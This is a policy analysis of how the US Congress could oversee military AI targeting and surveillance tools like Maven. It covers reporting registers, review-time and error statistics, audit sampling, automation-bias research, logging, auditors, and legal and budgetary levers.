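| Campaign statistics | Every quarter | Targets that software proposed and targets that people proposed; how many officers rejected or changed; review times; reviewers on duty; confirmed errors; civilians killed and injured |
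| Surveillance statistics | Every quarter | Searches by people and by AI agents; people searched for; Americans whose information the system retrieved or inferred; leads that proved wrong |
| Incident report | Within 48 hours, then updated every 30 days | What happened; the model version and data involved; what the software recommended; what the reviewer saw and for how long; warnings and overrides; civilian harm; repairs |

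The most important entry in the register is the system's role in the decision. Officials should have to choose it from a fixed list, such as detecting objects, nominating targets, ranking them, pairing them with weapons or assessing damage. Otherwise they could describe a language model only as an add-on to Maven. The age of the data is almost as important, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests. If the register had listed the share of target files that nobody had checked in five years, the committees could have seen the general problem of unchecked data before the war, although the figure would not have identified that particular school.

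The statistics should separate the software's proposals from people's. Suppose officers reject 3% of the targets that software proposes and 10% of those that analysts propose. The software may be more accurate, or the officers may be checking its proposals less carefully. A committee can't determine which from the rates alone, but it can use them to decide where to send an auditor.

An incident report should give the model version so that the committees can look it up in the register and see who else is using it. The first report will have gaps, and without a duty to update it, officials could say for months that an investigation was ongoing, as they did over Minab.

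### What the 2026 proposals would provide

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, comes closest to a register. It would require the Pentagon to track the version history, performance, security and compliance of AI systems on its shared platforms. That requirement would exclude platforms built for "a single program, system, or mission application", and the related annual report to Congress would cover only progress toward deploying models within 30 days. Another section of the draft would be more useful. It would require the Pentagon to report twice a year through 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed under its new policy on AI and force, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Maven should appear in those reports, because the policy would cover software that recommends targets.

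Representative Yassamin Ansari's proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require the Pentagon to assess how accurate its AI tools were in the Iran war, including false positives (things wrongly flagged as targets) and false negatives (targets missed). The Pentagon would also have to determine whether any system chose a target or authorized an attack without a person's involvement. The report would cover February 28 to June 10, so it would leave out the strikes that resumed in July. Ansari did not ask how long people spent on each decision, which would reveal more than whether they were involved.

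Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill has the best provision on harm. It would require reports to Congress twice a year on significant uses of military AI, including how well human oversight worked and any incident that killed or injured civilians. Few of the 2026 bills specifically require reports on civilian harm or on overreliance, according to Just Security. But Schiff's bill would require records of target data and operators' actions only for weapons, and it exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets from that requirement. The Pentagon might therefore have to report on Maven without having to keep the records needed for an accurate report.

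The House draft's incident reporting program would cover any event in which an AI system "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm" or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A mistaken target recommendation should qualify, although officials could argue that the officer who approved it caused the harm. If an incident needed a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that it had made the planned repairs before continuing to use the system. That is a strong rule, but Congress would receive only annual counts and a summary of trends, not the individual reports.

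### Why the pace of a campaign can mislead

Many people can review targets at once, so the time available to check each one depends on the number of reviewers. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if the military had 50 reviewers and each worked one eight-hour shift, they would have 400 hours between them, or 24 minutes per target. With five reviewers, it would be 2.4 minutes.

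These staffing levels are illustrative, but one real example suggests that actual numbers could be small. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during Operation Iraqi Freedom. Twenty reviewers working one shift each would have just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

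An average can mislead too. If the 50 reviewers spent five minutes on each of 900 targets and more than three hours on each of the other 100, the average would still be 24 minutes. The Pentagon should therefore report the median, which would be five minutes in this example, and the time spent on the fastest tenth of reviews. It should also give separate times for analysts, lawyers and commanders, because if all three look at every target in turn, 24 minutes of total review is an average of eight minutes each.

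Planners may have studied a missile base for weeks before a war, so a commander might need only a minute to confirm that nothing has changed. For targets studied in advance, the report should give the date of the last full review.

### How much an audit can prove

Officials will not discover every error, so someone has to check a sample. Suppose auditors pick 300 targets at random from a campaign of 17,000, Airwars's combined count of US and Israeli strikes, and find no mistakes. If 1% of all the targets were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

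That would be a good result, but 1% of 17,000 is 170 targets, and any of them could be a school. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 17 targets, the auditors would need to check nine or ten times as many cases without finding a mistake.

A random sample can also include too few of the targets where mistakes matter most. If 200 of the 17,000 targets were close to a school or hospital, a sample of 300 would include only three or four of them. Auditors should check all 200 and report the result separately, because adding them to the sample would distort the overall error rate.

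It takes even more cases to show that software makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose the true error rates are 1% for software and 2% for people. These rates are also illustrative. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing an improvement that does not exist, auditors need about this many cases in each group:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800

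The first two numbers are the standard statistical values for a 5% risk and an 80% chance. The rest of the formula reflects how much the results vary and how small the difference is. With only 300 cases in each group, the auditors would miss the difference about three times out of four. The groups also have to be comparable. If analysts keep the hardest cases for themselves, the software will look better than it is.

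Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow certain waivers for autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work, according to Just Security. Because such errors are rare, a demonstration with a few dozen targets would prove almost nothing about whether a weapon met that standard.

To catch mistakes like the one at Minab, auditors also need information that the original reviewers did not use, such as recent images and, where possible, reports from people on the ground. "Error" should mean that the place or person did not match the description in the file, whether or not the weapon hit its aim point.

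### What human approval proves

Defenders of AI targeting often point out that a person approves every strike. That approval is worth less if the person relies too much on automated advice, a tendency called *automation bias*. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct test of this bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had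 done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets still followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

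The cadets did much better, so the experiment does not suggest that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But they accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations, even though the correct answer was visible and they had already given their own. An officer who sees the software's suggestion first has less protection against its mistakes, and an outdated map may have no visible errors. If software made 10,000 recommendations and 2% were wrong, reviewers who performed like the cadets would approve about 17 wrong targets.

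The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested. The label had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct, though it makes sense to trust a tested system more. An official statement that Maven had passed its tests could make officers less careful in conditions the tests did not cover.

The evidence is thin. The cadets made only 20 of these mistakes, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also could not measure how often people overlook something because the software did not flag it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, perhaps because they had more reason to check. Legislators cannot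 learn from these studies how often officers in a real campaign accept bad recommendations.

Rejecting the software's advice isn't always safer. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Frequent overrides can therefore mean that officers are thinking for themselves or ignoring a tool that is usually right.

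Human approval is weak evidence that the reviewer exercised judgment unless the Pentagon also reports what the reviewer saw, how much time they had and whether they formed a view before seeing the software's answer. Schiff's bill says that tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment, but it should require tests to include this. The WARP Act, a bill by Mark Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects people's performance and in which jobs the effects matter most. That could give legislators evidence on serving officers, which they need more than another survey of students.

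### Logs from the first day

The software must record most of these figures from its first day of use, or they won't exist. Investigators can't reconstruct them later, because the Pentagon may replace a model within weeks, and an officer who reviewed hundreds of targets may not remember a particular one. Several of the 2026 bills would require logs or other records, but Just Security notes that they give little guidance on what to keep.

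For each target, the log should contain the model version, the data the model used and its date, the model's recommendation, what appeared on the reviewer's screen, how long the reviewer looked and what they decided. The Pentagon should also keep old versions of its models so that investigators can rerun a case. Once records are deleted, even a cooperative agency may be unable to answer questions, as with the email subject lines that Norway's foreign intelligence service deleted.

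Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping logs. If the record for each target took up 50 megabytes, records for 12,000 targets would take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Drone video would need much more space, but the log could point to a copy kept elsewhere.

Someone might also change the logs after a strike goes wrong. To guard against this, the system could send an outside inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. The inspector could later confirm that the records were unchanged without having held any secret data. A fingerprint cannot show whether the original entries were true, so auditors would still have to compare some of them with other evidence.

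### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general is well placed to check AI targeting because the office's staff have security clearances and broad access to the department's records. Its critical findings on the department's civilian-harm plan show that it can reach conclusions the department doesn't welcome.

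The defense secretary can, however, stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if that is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days, so legislators would at least know that the secretary had stopped it. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

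The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress, so it is more independent of the president than auditors in the executive branch. It can examine how the Pentagon buys, tests and uses AI, and it usually publishes its findings. A committee could ask it to draw a random sample of targets and check the Pentagon's statistics, as long as Congress paid for staff who understood targeting.

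GAO has much less access to intelligence agencies. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded in 1988 that GAO had no authority to audit intelligence activities. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but withhold information it wants for reviews of core intelligence work, including analysis and analytical techniques. An agency could easily describe a model that finds targets in satellite images as an analytical technique.

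Maven's move to the Pentagon's AI office should make the system easier to audit. But auditors may still be unable to see the intelligence that goes into it, and outdated intelligence seems to have been the main problem at Minab. Congress could solve the access problem by letting GAO examine any system that influences the choice of targets, along with the underlying data, whichever agency owns them.

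### The Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office in May 2025. The cuts have eliminated nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

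POGO says the cuts eliminated more than half of the office's staff and removed 99 programs from its oversight list. CBS News, citing fiscal 2025 budget documents, reported that the office had been evaluating over 230 weapons systems. The cuts may not explain the whole reduction, since GAO found several contributing factors.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization made some processes more efficient, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". It also asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those that use a faster buying process. AI tools could fall into either group. Schiff's bill would close part of this gap by requiring testing regardless of how the Pentagon bought the system.

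The same bill would put the test office in charge of a central collection of incidents and system failures. The office suits this role because it does not run the programs it judges. But GAO noted that the office relies on a contractor to manage its test data and may need more secure workspace for classified programs. Congress would have to provide staff and secure computers for the new duty.

By August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. They may in the short term, but a fault in a targeting system can be very expensive if the military first discovers it in a war.

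### Contractors and whistleblowers

AI suppliers know when they have changed a model, how it performed in their tests and which faults customers have reported. Contracts should require them to give this information to the Pentagon's auditors as well as to the program office, which may not want to hear about problems with its system. Suppliers also have reasons to play down errors, and they may know little about classified operations. Anthropic, for example, had to ask the Pentagon how it was using Claude. Suppliers' reports would be good evidence about the software but not about what happened in a strike.

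Employees may be the only people who know that an official report is false. Existing laws protect service members who go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and they also cover many contractors' employees. The House draft would add a protected way for staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level to report AI incidents. But it would bar retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so a manager could cite a second reason for punishing someone. The reports would go to a Pentagon official, and Congress would see only the yearly summary.

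An intelligence agency employee with an urgent concern normally takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees, but may fail to do so. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. A law on AI should let the inspector general send such complaints to the committees directly.

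### Would the figures help an enemy?

Some details in a report would help an enemy. An enemy that knew a current system was bad at recognizing tanks in snow, as Maven was in early tests, could move its tanks when it snowed, and if it knew how many reviewers were on duty, it could set out decoys to overwhelm them. Information on data sources, weak spots and current staffing therefore belongs in a classified annex.

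The argument is much weaker for totals. Officials have already given totals for munitions and targets in the Iran war in public testimony and a court filing, so the government could also publish the share of software recommendations that officers rejected over a whole campaign. Waiting three months to publish that figure would make it less useful to an enemy. If the military has used a system in only one or two raids, the Pentagon could combine that system's results with those of similar systems so that nobody could work out what happened in a particular raid.

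### Could officials game the figures?

Once a number affects budgets or promotions, people will try to improve it. If Congress praised long review times, officers could leave a target open on the screen while they did something else. If it wanted more rejections, they could reject suggestions that nobody would have used anyway. The easiest way to report few errors is not to look for them, so a figure like the Pentagon's count of no civilian casualties for 2022 means little without an outside check.

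Congress should compare the figures with one another rather than set a target for any single one. Long review times are weak evidence of careful review if an audit still finds many mistakes. An increase in incident reports may be a good sign in the first years of a program, because staff may have started to report problems they used to ignore.

Auditors can also test the reviewers. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add images of weapons to scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. Auditors could similarly give reviewers 200 old cases that contain known mistakes, such as a clinic labeled as a barracks, and count how many they approve. They would have to run the test on a separate copy of the system so that no fake target could reach a pilot. They should also choose the cases themselves and change them each time, since a unit that knew which cases to expect could get a perfect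 score without reviewing more carefully.

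## Who should receive reports, and what can follow from them

A good report on AI targeting still has to reach the legislators who oversee the system, and they need some power to act on it. Most of the 2026 bills would send reports to only some of the committees that should receive them, and include little about what happens if no report arrives.

### One system, two sets of committees

At Minab, Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The intelligence committees oversee that agency and the armed services committees oversee the command, so a report to only one set of committees would have explained only part of the failure. Gillibrand's bill would inform only the armed services committees, and the Senate's intelligence bill would send its review of AI targeting only to the intelligence committees.

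The two chambers also divide jurisdiction differently. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee excludes tactical military intelligence that serves no national policymaking function, while House rules expressly give tactical intelligence to the House Intelligence Committee. If Maven flags a truck for a battalion, the House committee can claim jurisdiction, but the Senate committee may not be able to.

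A reporting law should therefore name both the defense and intelligence committees, whichever agency runs the software. Section 1615 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would send a strategy on surveillance and reconnaissance to both groups. The judiciary committees should also receive reports on software that searches data about people in the United States.

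More recipients could mean more leaks and more briefings. A single document and a joint briefing would avoid most of the extra work. The added risk of leaks is probably small, since tens of thousands of people already use Maven and all these committees together have a few hundred members.

### Who needs to see what

| Readers | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| The eight leaders | Notice of a single operation that is about to start |
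| All members of the responsible committees | The register of systems, quarterly statistics and incident reports |
| Cleared technical staff | Logs, test results and the auditors' samples |
| Every member of Congress | Legal interpretations, and totals for a whole campaign |
| The public | Unclassified totals, about three months later |

The government's interpretations of laws should go to every member of the legislature because all members vote on renewing those laws. When Congress renewed section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2011, most members did not know how the government interpreted it.

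Technical staff matter because few legislators can tell whether an error rate comes from a fair sample. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Hiring one specialist for each party on the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers would add only 12 people, but the executive branch could refuse to give them security clearances. When President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA, he objected to a section that required security clearances for certain people, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025). He said he would carry it out only as far as his constitutional control of sensitive information allowed. Committees could avoid that dispute by training staff who already hold clearances.

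The Justice Department concluded in 2017 that individual members, including a committee's top minority member, cannot conduct oversight on Congress's behalf unless their chamber or committee authorizes it. Agencies may answer these members' letters as a courtesy. A chair from the president's party can therefore keep colleagues uninformed by not requesting information.

Each report should reach the chair and the ranking member on the same day, and the ranking member should be able to request the file on any incident. A 1928 law offers a model by letting any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from an agency. Republicans will be the minority on the House and Senate committees from January, so both parties have a reason to want such a rule.

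### When to narrow access, and when to widen it

A law on AI could let officials limit a report to the eight leaders, as with covert action, but only if all of these were true:

- The information concerns an operation that is imminent or under way, or a flaw that an enemy could exploit immediately.
- Fewer people outside Congress know it than the committees have members.
- The other committee members learn that the report exists and which system it concerns.

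The full committees should get the report within sixty days, or immediately if the operation ends, the military uses the same tool in another operation, or a credible account of civilian deaths arrives before then.

Under these tests, officials could have told only the eight leaders about any use of Claude in the Maduro raid until January 3, when Trump announced the operation. They could not have restricted a general report on Maven in this way during the Iran war, because far too many people use the system.

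### Questions, hearings and publication

The mildest consequence of a bad or missing report is that officials face a question they can decline to answer. On June 17, 2026, a reporter asked Trump about the investigation into Minab, and he replied, "I could have a report for you tomorrow" (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). Four months later, the Pentagon still had not released the report.

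Hearings put officials on the record, as when Admiral Cooper had to tell senators how few civilian casualty investigations were open. A committee can also issue a subpoena, but the Justice Department does not prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions, and civil lawsuits to enforce it are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, a delay in which the military could have replaced an AI model many times.

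Congress can also publish what it has learned. The rules of both chambers let their intelligence committees vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide whether to release it. In 2018 House Republicans used this procedure to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, with Trump's approval. Neither chamber appears to have used it successfully over a president's objection. The armed services committees have no equivalent procedure, which is another reason to send reports to the intelligence committees as well.

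### Withholding travel money

The administration gave at least 13 briefings on the boat strikes without settling lawmakers' concerns, according to NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*. In 2025 Republicans and Democrats in Congress then agreed to withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of the strikes and the orders behind them, as Michigan Public reported in *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* (2025). The restriction became part of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18.

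Hegseth made a partial concession before the bill became law. On December 16 he said that all members of the two committees would see the full video of the September 2 attack, in which a second strike killed survivors, and would hear from the admiral who ordered it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025). He refused to distribute the video more widely. The threat to his budget probably contributed to the concession, though both parties were also pressuring him publicly.

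But the committees did not get everything they wanted. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a new travel restriction to its fiscal 2027 bill and again demanded unedited video of the strikes. It also asked for:

- the investigations into Minab and three strikes in Yemen
- the unredacted investigation of the Maduro raid
- the Pentagon's procedures for notifying Congress of sensitive military operations

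Stassis writes that the new restriction would cut the travel money to 25%, while Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth faces bipartisan retaliation that would freeze his travel budget*, relaying Politico, says that the office could still spend 75%. The second version is more likely because it matches the 2026 law and the House's bill.

A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to send Congress *execute orders*, the formal orders that start operations. The House Armed Services Committee draft would withhold the money until Hegseth certified that the Pentagon had sent every order the law covers. The committee's Democrats describe this as an effort to compel such reporting. The Pentagon has probably not been following the law reliably, since Congress would otherwise have little need for the new clause.

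The penalty is small, affecting part of one office's travel budget in a bill that authorized $901 billion. The first restriction applied only to money for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, and its replacement is in the unfinished 2027 bill. The same Senate committee was much less willing to restrict the war itself. It rejected, by 14 votes to 13, an amendment to bar money for operations against Iran without authorization from Congress.

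Withholding money from the program that owes the report would make more sense. Section 216 of the Senate's bill does this by limiting funds for certain test instruments until the Pentagon reports on their design, according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor. For Maven, Congress could hold back money for new users and features until the quarterly figures arrived, but still provide enough to run and repair the system. That would put pressure on the office that has the data without taking a working tool away from troops.

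### Approval that lapses without a report

Congress could also make the authority to use an AI system expire unless a report arrives. For example, a senior official's approval of a targeting tool might last 120 days, with each quarterly report extending it. If no report came, the approval would end without a vote in Congress. Similarly, the law bans spending on covert action until the president signs a finding.

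This would probably get reports delivered on time, but they might still be dishonest. In 1981 Congress required President Reagan to certify every six months that El Salvador's government was making progress on human rights, or military aid would stop. He first did so on January 28, 1982, one day after US newspapers reported that Salvadoran troops had massacred villagers at El Mozote. He certified progress three more times, and in 1983 he vetoed a bill that would have extended the requirement.

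For AI, the approval should continue only if an independent official confirms that the report contains the required figures, whether or not they are flattering. The Pentagon's inspector general is a safer choice than the Government Accountability Office, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to the head of GAO, whom it can remove.

A sudden lapse during a war could endanger troops, so the law could first block only new uses of the tool, then allow 30 days before existing uses had to stop. Defenses against incoming missiles should be exempt.

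### Committee objections after *Chadha*

Coons and Reed's bill would have let any one of four committees stop the Pentagon from exempting an unmonitored weapon from its review rules. That clause probably conflicts with *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. Immigration law allowed the attorney general to suspend a deportation and allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel the suspension. Immigration officials suspended Chadha's deportation, but in 1975 the House voted to cancel the suspension for him and five others. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House could not do this alone, because an act that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. Justice Byron White, in dissent, warned that the ruling would undermine similar clauses in nearly 200 laws. Without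 them, he argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or give agencies power it could not easily check.

Under the U.S. Senate text of the bill, the objection of a committee, an even smaller part of Congress than one chamber, would decide whether the defense secretary had to follow the review rules. The House's vote against Chadha only restored the ordinary rule, which was deportation, so defenders could not easily distinguish the committee's objection by saying that it only leaves the ordinary rules in place.

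If a court struck down the objection clause, the result could be worse than having no clause. In *Chadha* the Court removed Congress's veto but kept the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. If a court treated the AI bill the same way, the Pentagon could exempt a weapon 30 days after giving notice, even if the committees objected. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the exemption ends if the objection clause is invalid. Or it could require only notice and a waiting period, which the Court distinguished from a veto.

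A committee's objection can restrain the Pentagon even when it isn't legally binding. By longstanding practice, the Pentagon asks the four defense committees for approval before it moves large sums between accounts. It usually respects a refusal because Congress can reduce the Pentagon's authority to move money. In March 2019, however, it transferred $1 billion for Trump's border wall after the House Armed Services Committee denied the request.

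The committees still have leverage of this kind. The administration wants authority to transfer $10 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). A committee that objected to an AI weapon could threaten to cut that amount, and the Pentagon might give way if it needed the money more than the weapon.

### A required vote

Gillibrand's rule for new autonomous weapons avoids the problem in *Chadha*, because both chambers would have to approve each weapon and the president would sign the resolution.

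A law that lets Congress vote to *disapprove* a weapon would be much weaker. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law on arms exports so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

Required approval suits only a few decisions a year, such as whether to field a new weapon that chooses its own targets. Members could not judge dozens of software updates, and would probably approve them without reading much. Fast procedures are also less secure than they look, because each chamber can change its own rules.

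### Why members rarely win in court

When a president ignores a reporting duty or the 60-day limit, members of Congress sometimes sue, but courts usually dismiss the cases. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, House members led by Tom Campbell challenged the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted more than 60 days. A House vote to authorize the air war had failed in a 213 to 213 tie, but the House had also refused to order a withdrawal, and Congress had funded the campaign. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the members had no *standing*, the personal injury needed to sue. It said they could have used their votes, including on funding, to stop the president.

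Ten House members led by Dennis Kucinich sued over the military action in Libya in 2011, and a district judge dismissed *Kucinich v. Obama* for the same reason. The rulings keep judges from settling disputes that members have lost in Congress. But the judges who issued them assumed that Congress can easily stop a war, even though the president can veto a law that would end it.

Members of Congress have a better chance when they sue over withheld information than over lost influence, because being denied a document is a more specific injury. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed Democratic members to sue under a 1928 law for records about Trump's hotel in Washington. The members later dropped the case, and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023, so it is not binding precedent. It still suggests that Congress should give named members an explicit right to each AI report.

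### Reports that nobody reads

Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2010 that the number of reports the Pentagon wrote for Congress had grown from 37 in 1970 to more than 700 in the latest yearly cycle. That is almost three for every working day. There seems to be no good current count of how many reports the Pentagon owes or how many are late. Even prominent reports can be late, as the civilian casualty reports of 2025 and 2026 were.

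Recipients neglect reports too. Before the 2002 vote on the Iraq war, the intelligence agencies gave Congress a 92-page assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The rest of the document explained some agencies' doubts more fully.

Congress has repeatedly tried to cut the number of reports it requires. A 1995 law ended many periodic reports from across the government after four years unless Congress chose to keep them. A 2015 defense law did something similar for the Pentagon, and Congress later set the end of 2021 as the final date. In the House Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, the intelligence subcommittee's section would repeal two duties that the subcommittee calls outdated, one on intelligence reforms and one on countering adversaries' information campaigns.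 Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version contains "plenty of reporting requirements".

Mass repeals risk ending useful reports that nobody remembers to save. It would be better to combine the AI reports into one quarterly document and drop any older report that duplicates it. Each committee should also assign a staff member from each party to read the document, and the committee should hold a closed hearing on it once a year. If two years pass without a hearing or a follow-up question, the committee should shorten the report or end it.

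### The president's secrets and Congress's money

Presidents claim a constitutional power to decide who sees national security information. In a December 2025 statement, Trump listed about two dozen sections of the new defense law that required reports to Congress and said he could withhold information that might harm national security or foreign relations. He singled out a duty to tell Congress about secret programs that fail or are compromised. According to the White House, he also interpreted several requirements for advance notice as applying only where notice was "feasible".

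The claim has some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a security clearance. The Supreme Court said that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a law. But the case did not involve a request from Congress, and the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and forbids spending without an appropriation.

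Executive branch lawyers argue that Congress cannot use funding to force a president to give up a constitutional power. That argument is strongest when Congress demands a particular secret, such as the name of a source, and threatens to cut off funding for something unrelated. It is much weaker when Congress refuses to fund the purchase or expansion of a targeting system until it learns how often the system is wrong. Congress has no duty to pay for software it cannot assess, and the president can still keep the figures secret.

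The administration's Office of Management and Budget also opposes the House's proposed policy on autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems on practical grounds. It says the policy would require metrics for hard-to-define qualities, such as the degree of "human involvement", and would slow down new capabilities that save American lives. Although no single number can measure human judgment, the Pentagon can, without delaying a strike, record how often people reject AI recommendations and how long they take to review them.

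Trump's statement did not name any of the fiscal 2026 law's main reporting duties on AI, such as those on waivers for autonomous weapons and on assessments of AI models. His lists were only examples, so he could still object to those duties later. The report on advanced AI, due on January 31, 2027, will be an early test. If the report is late or empty, the new Congress can respond through the next defense and spending bills.
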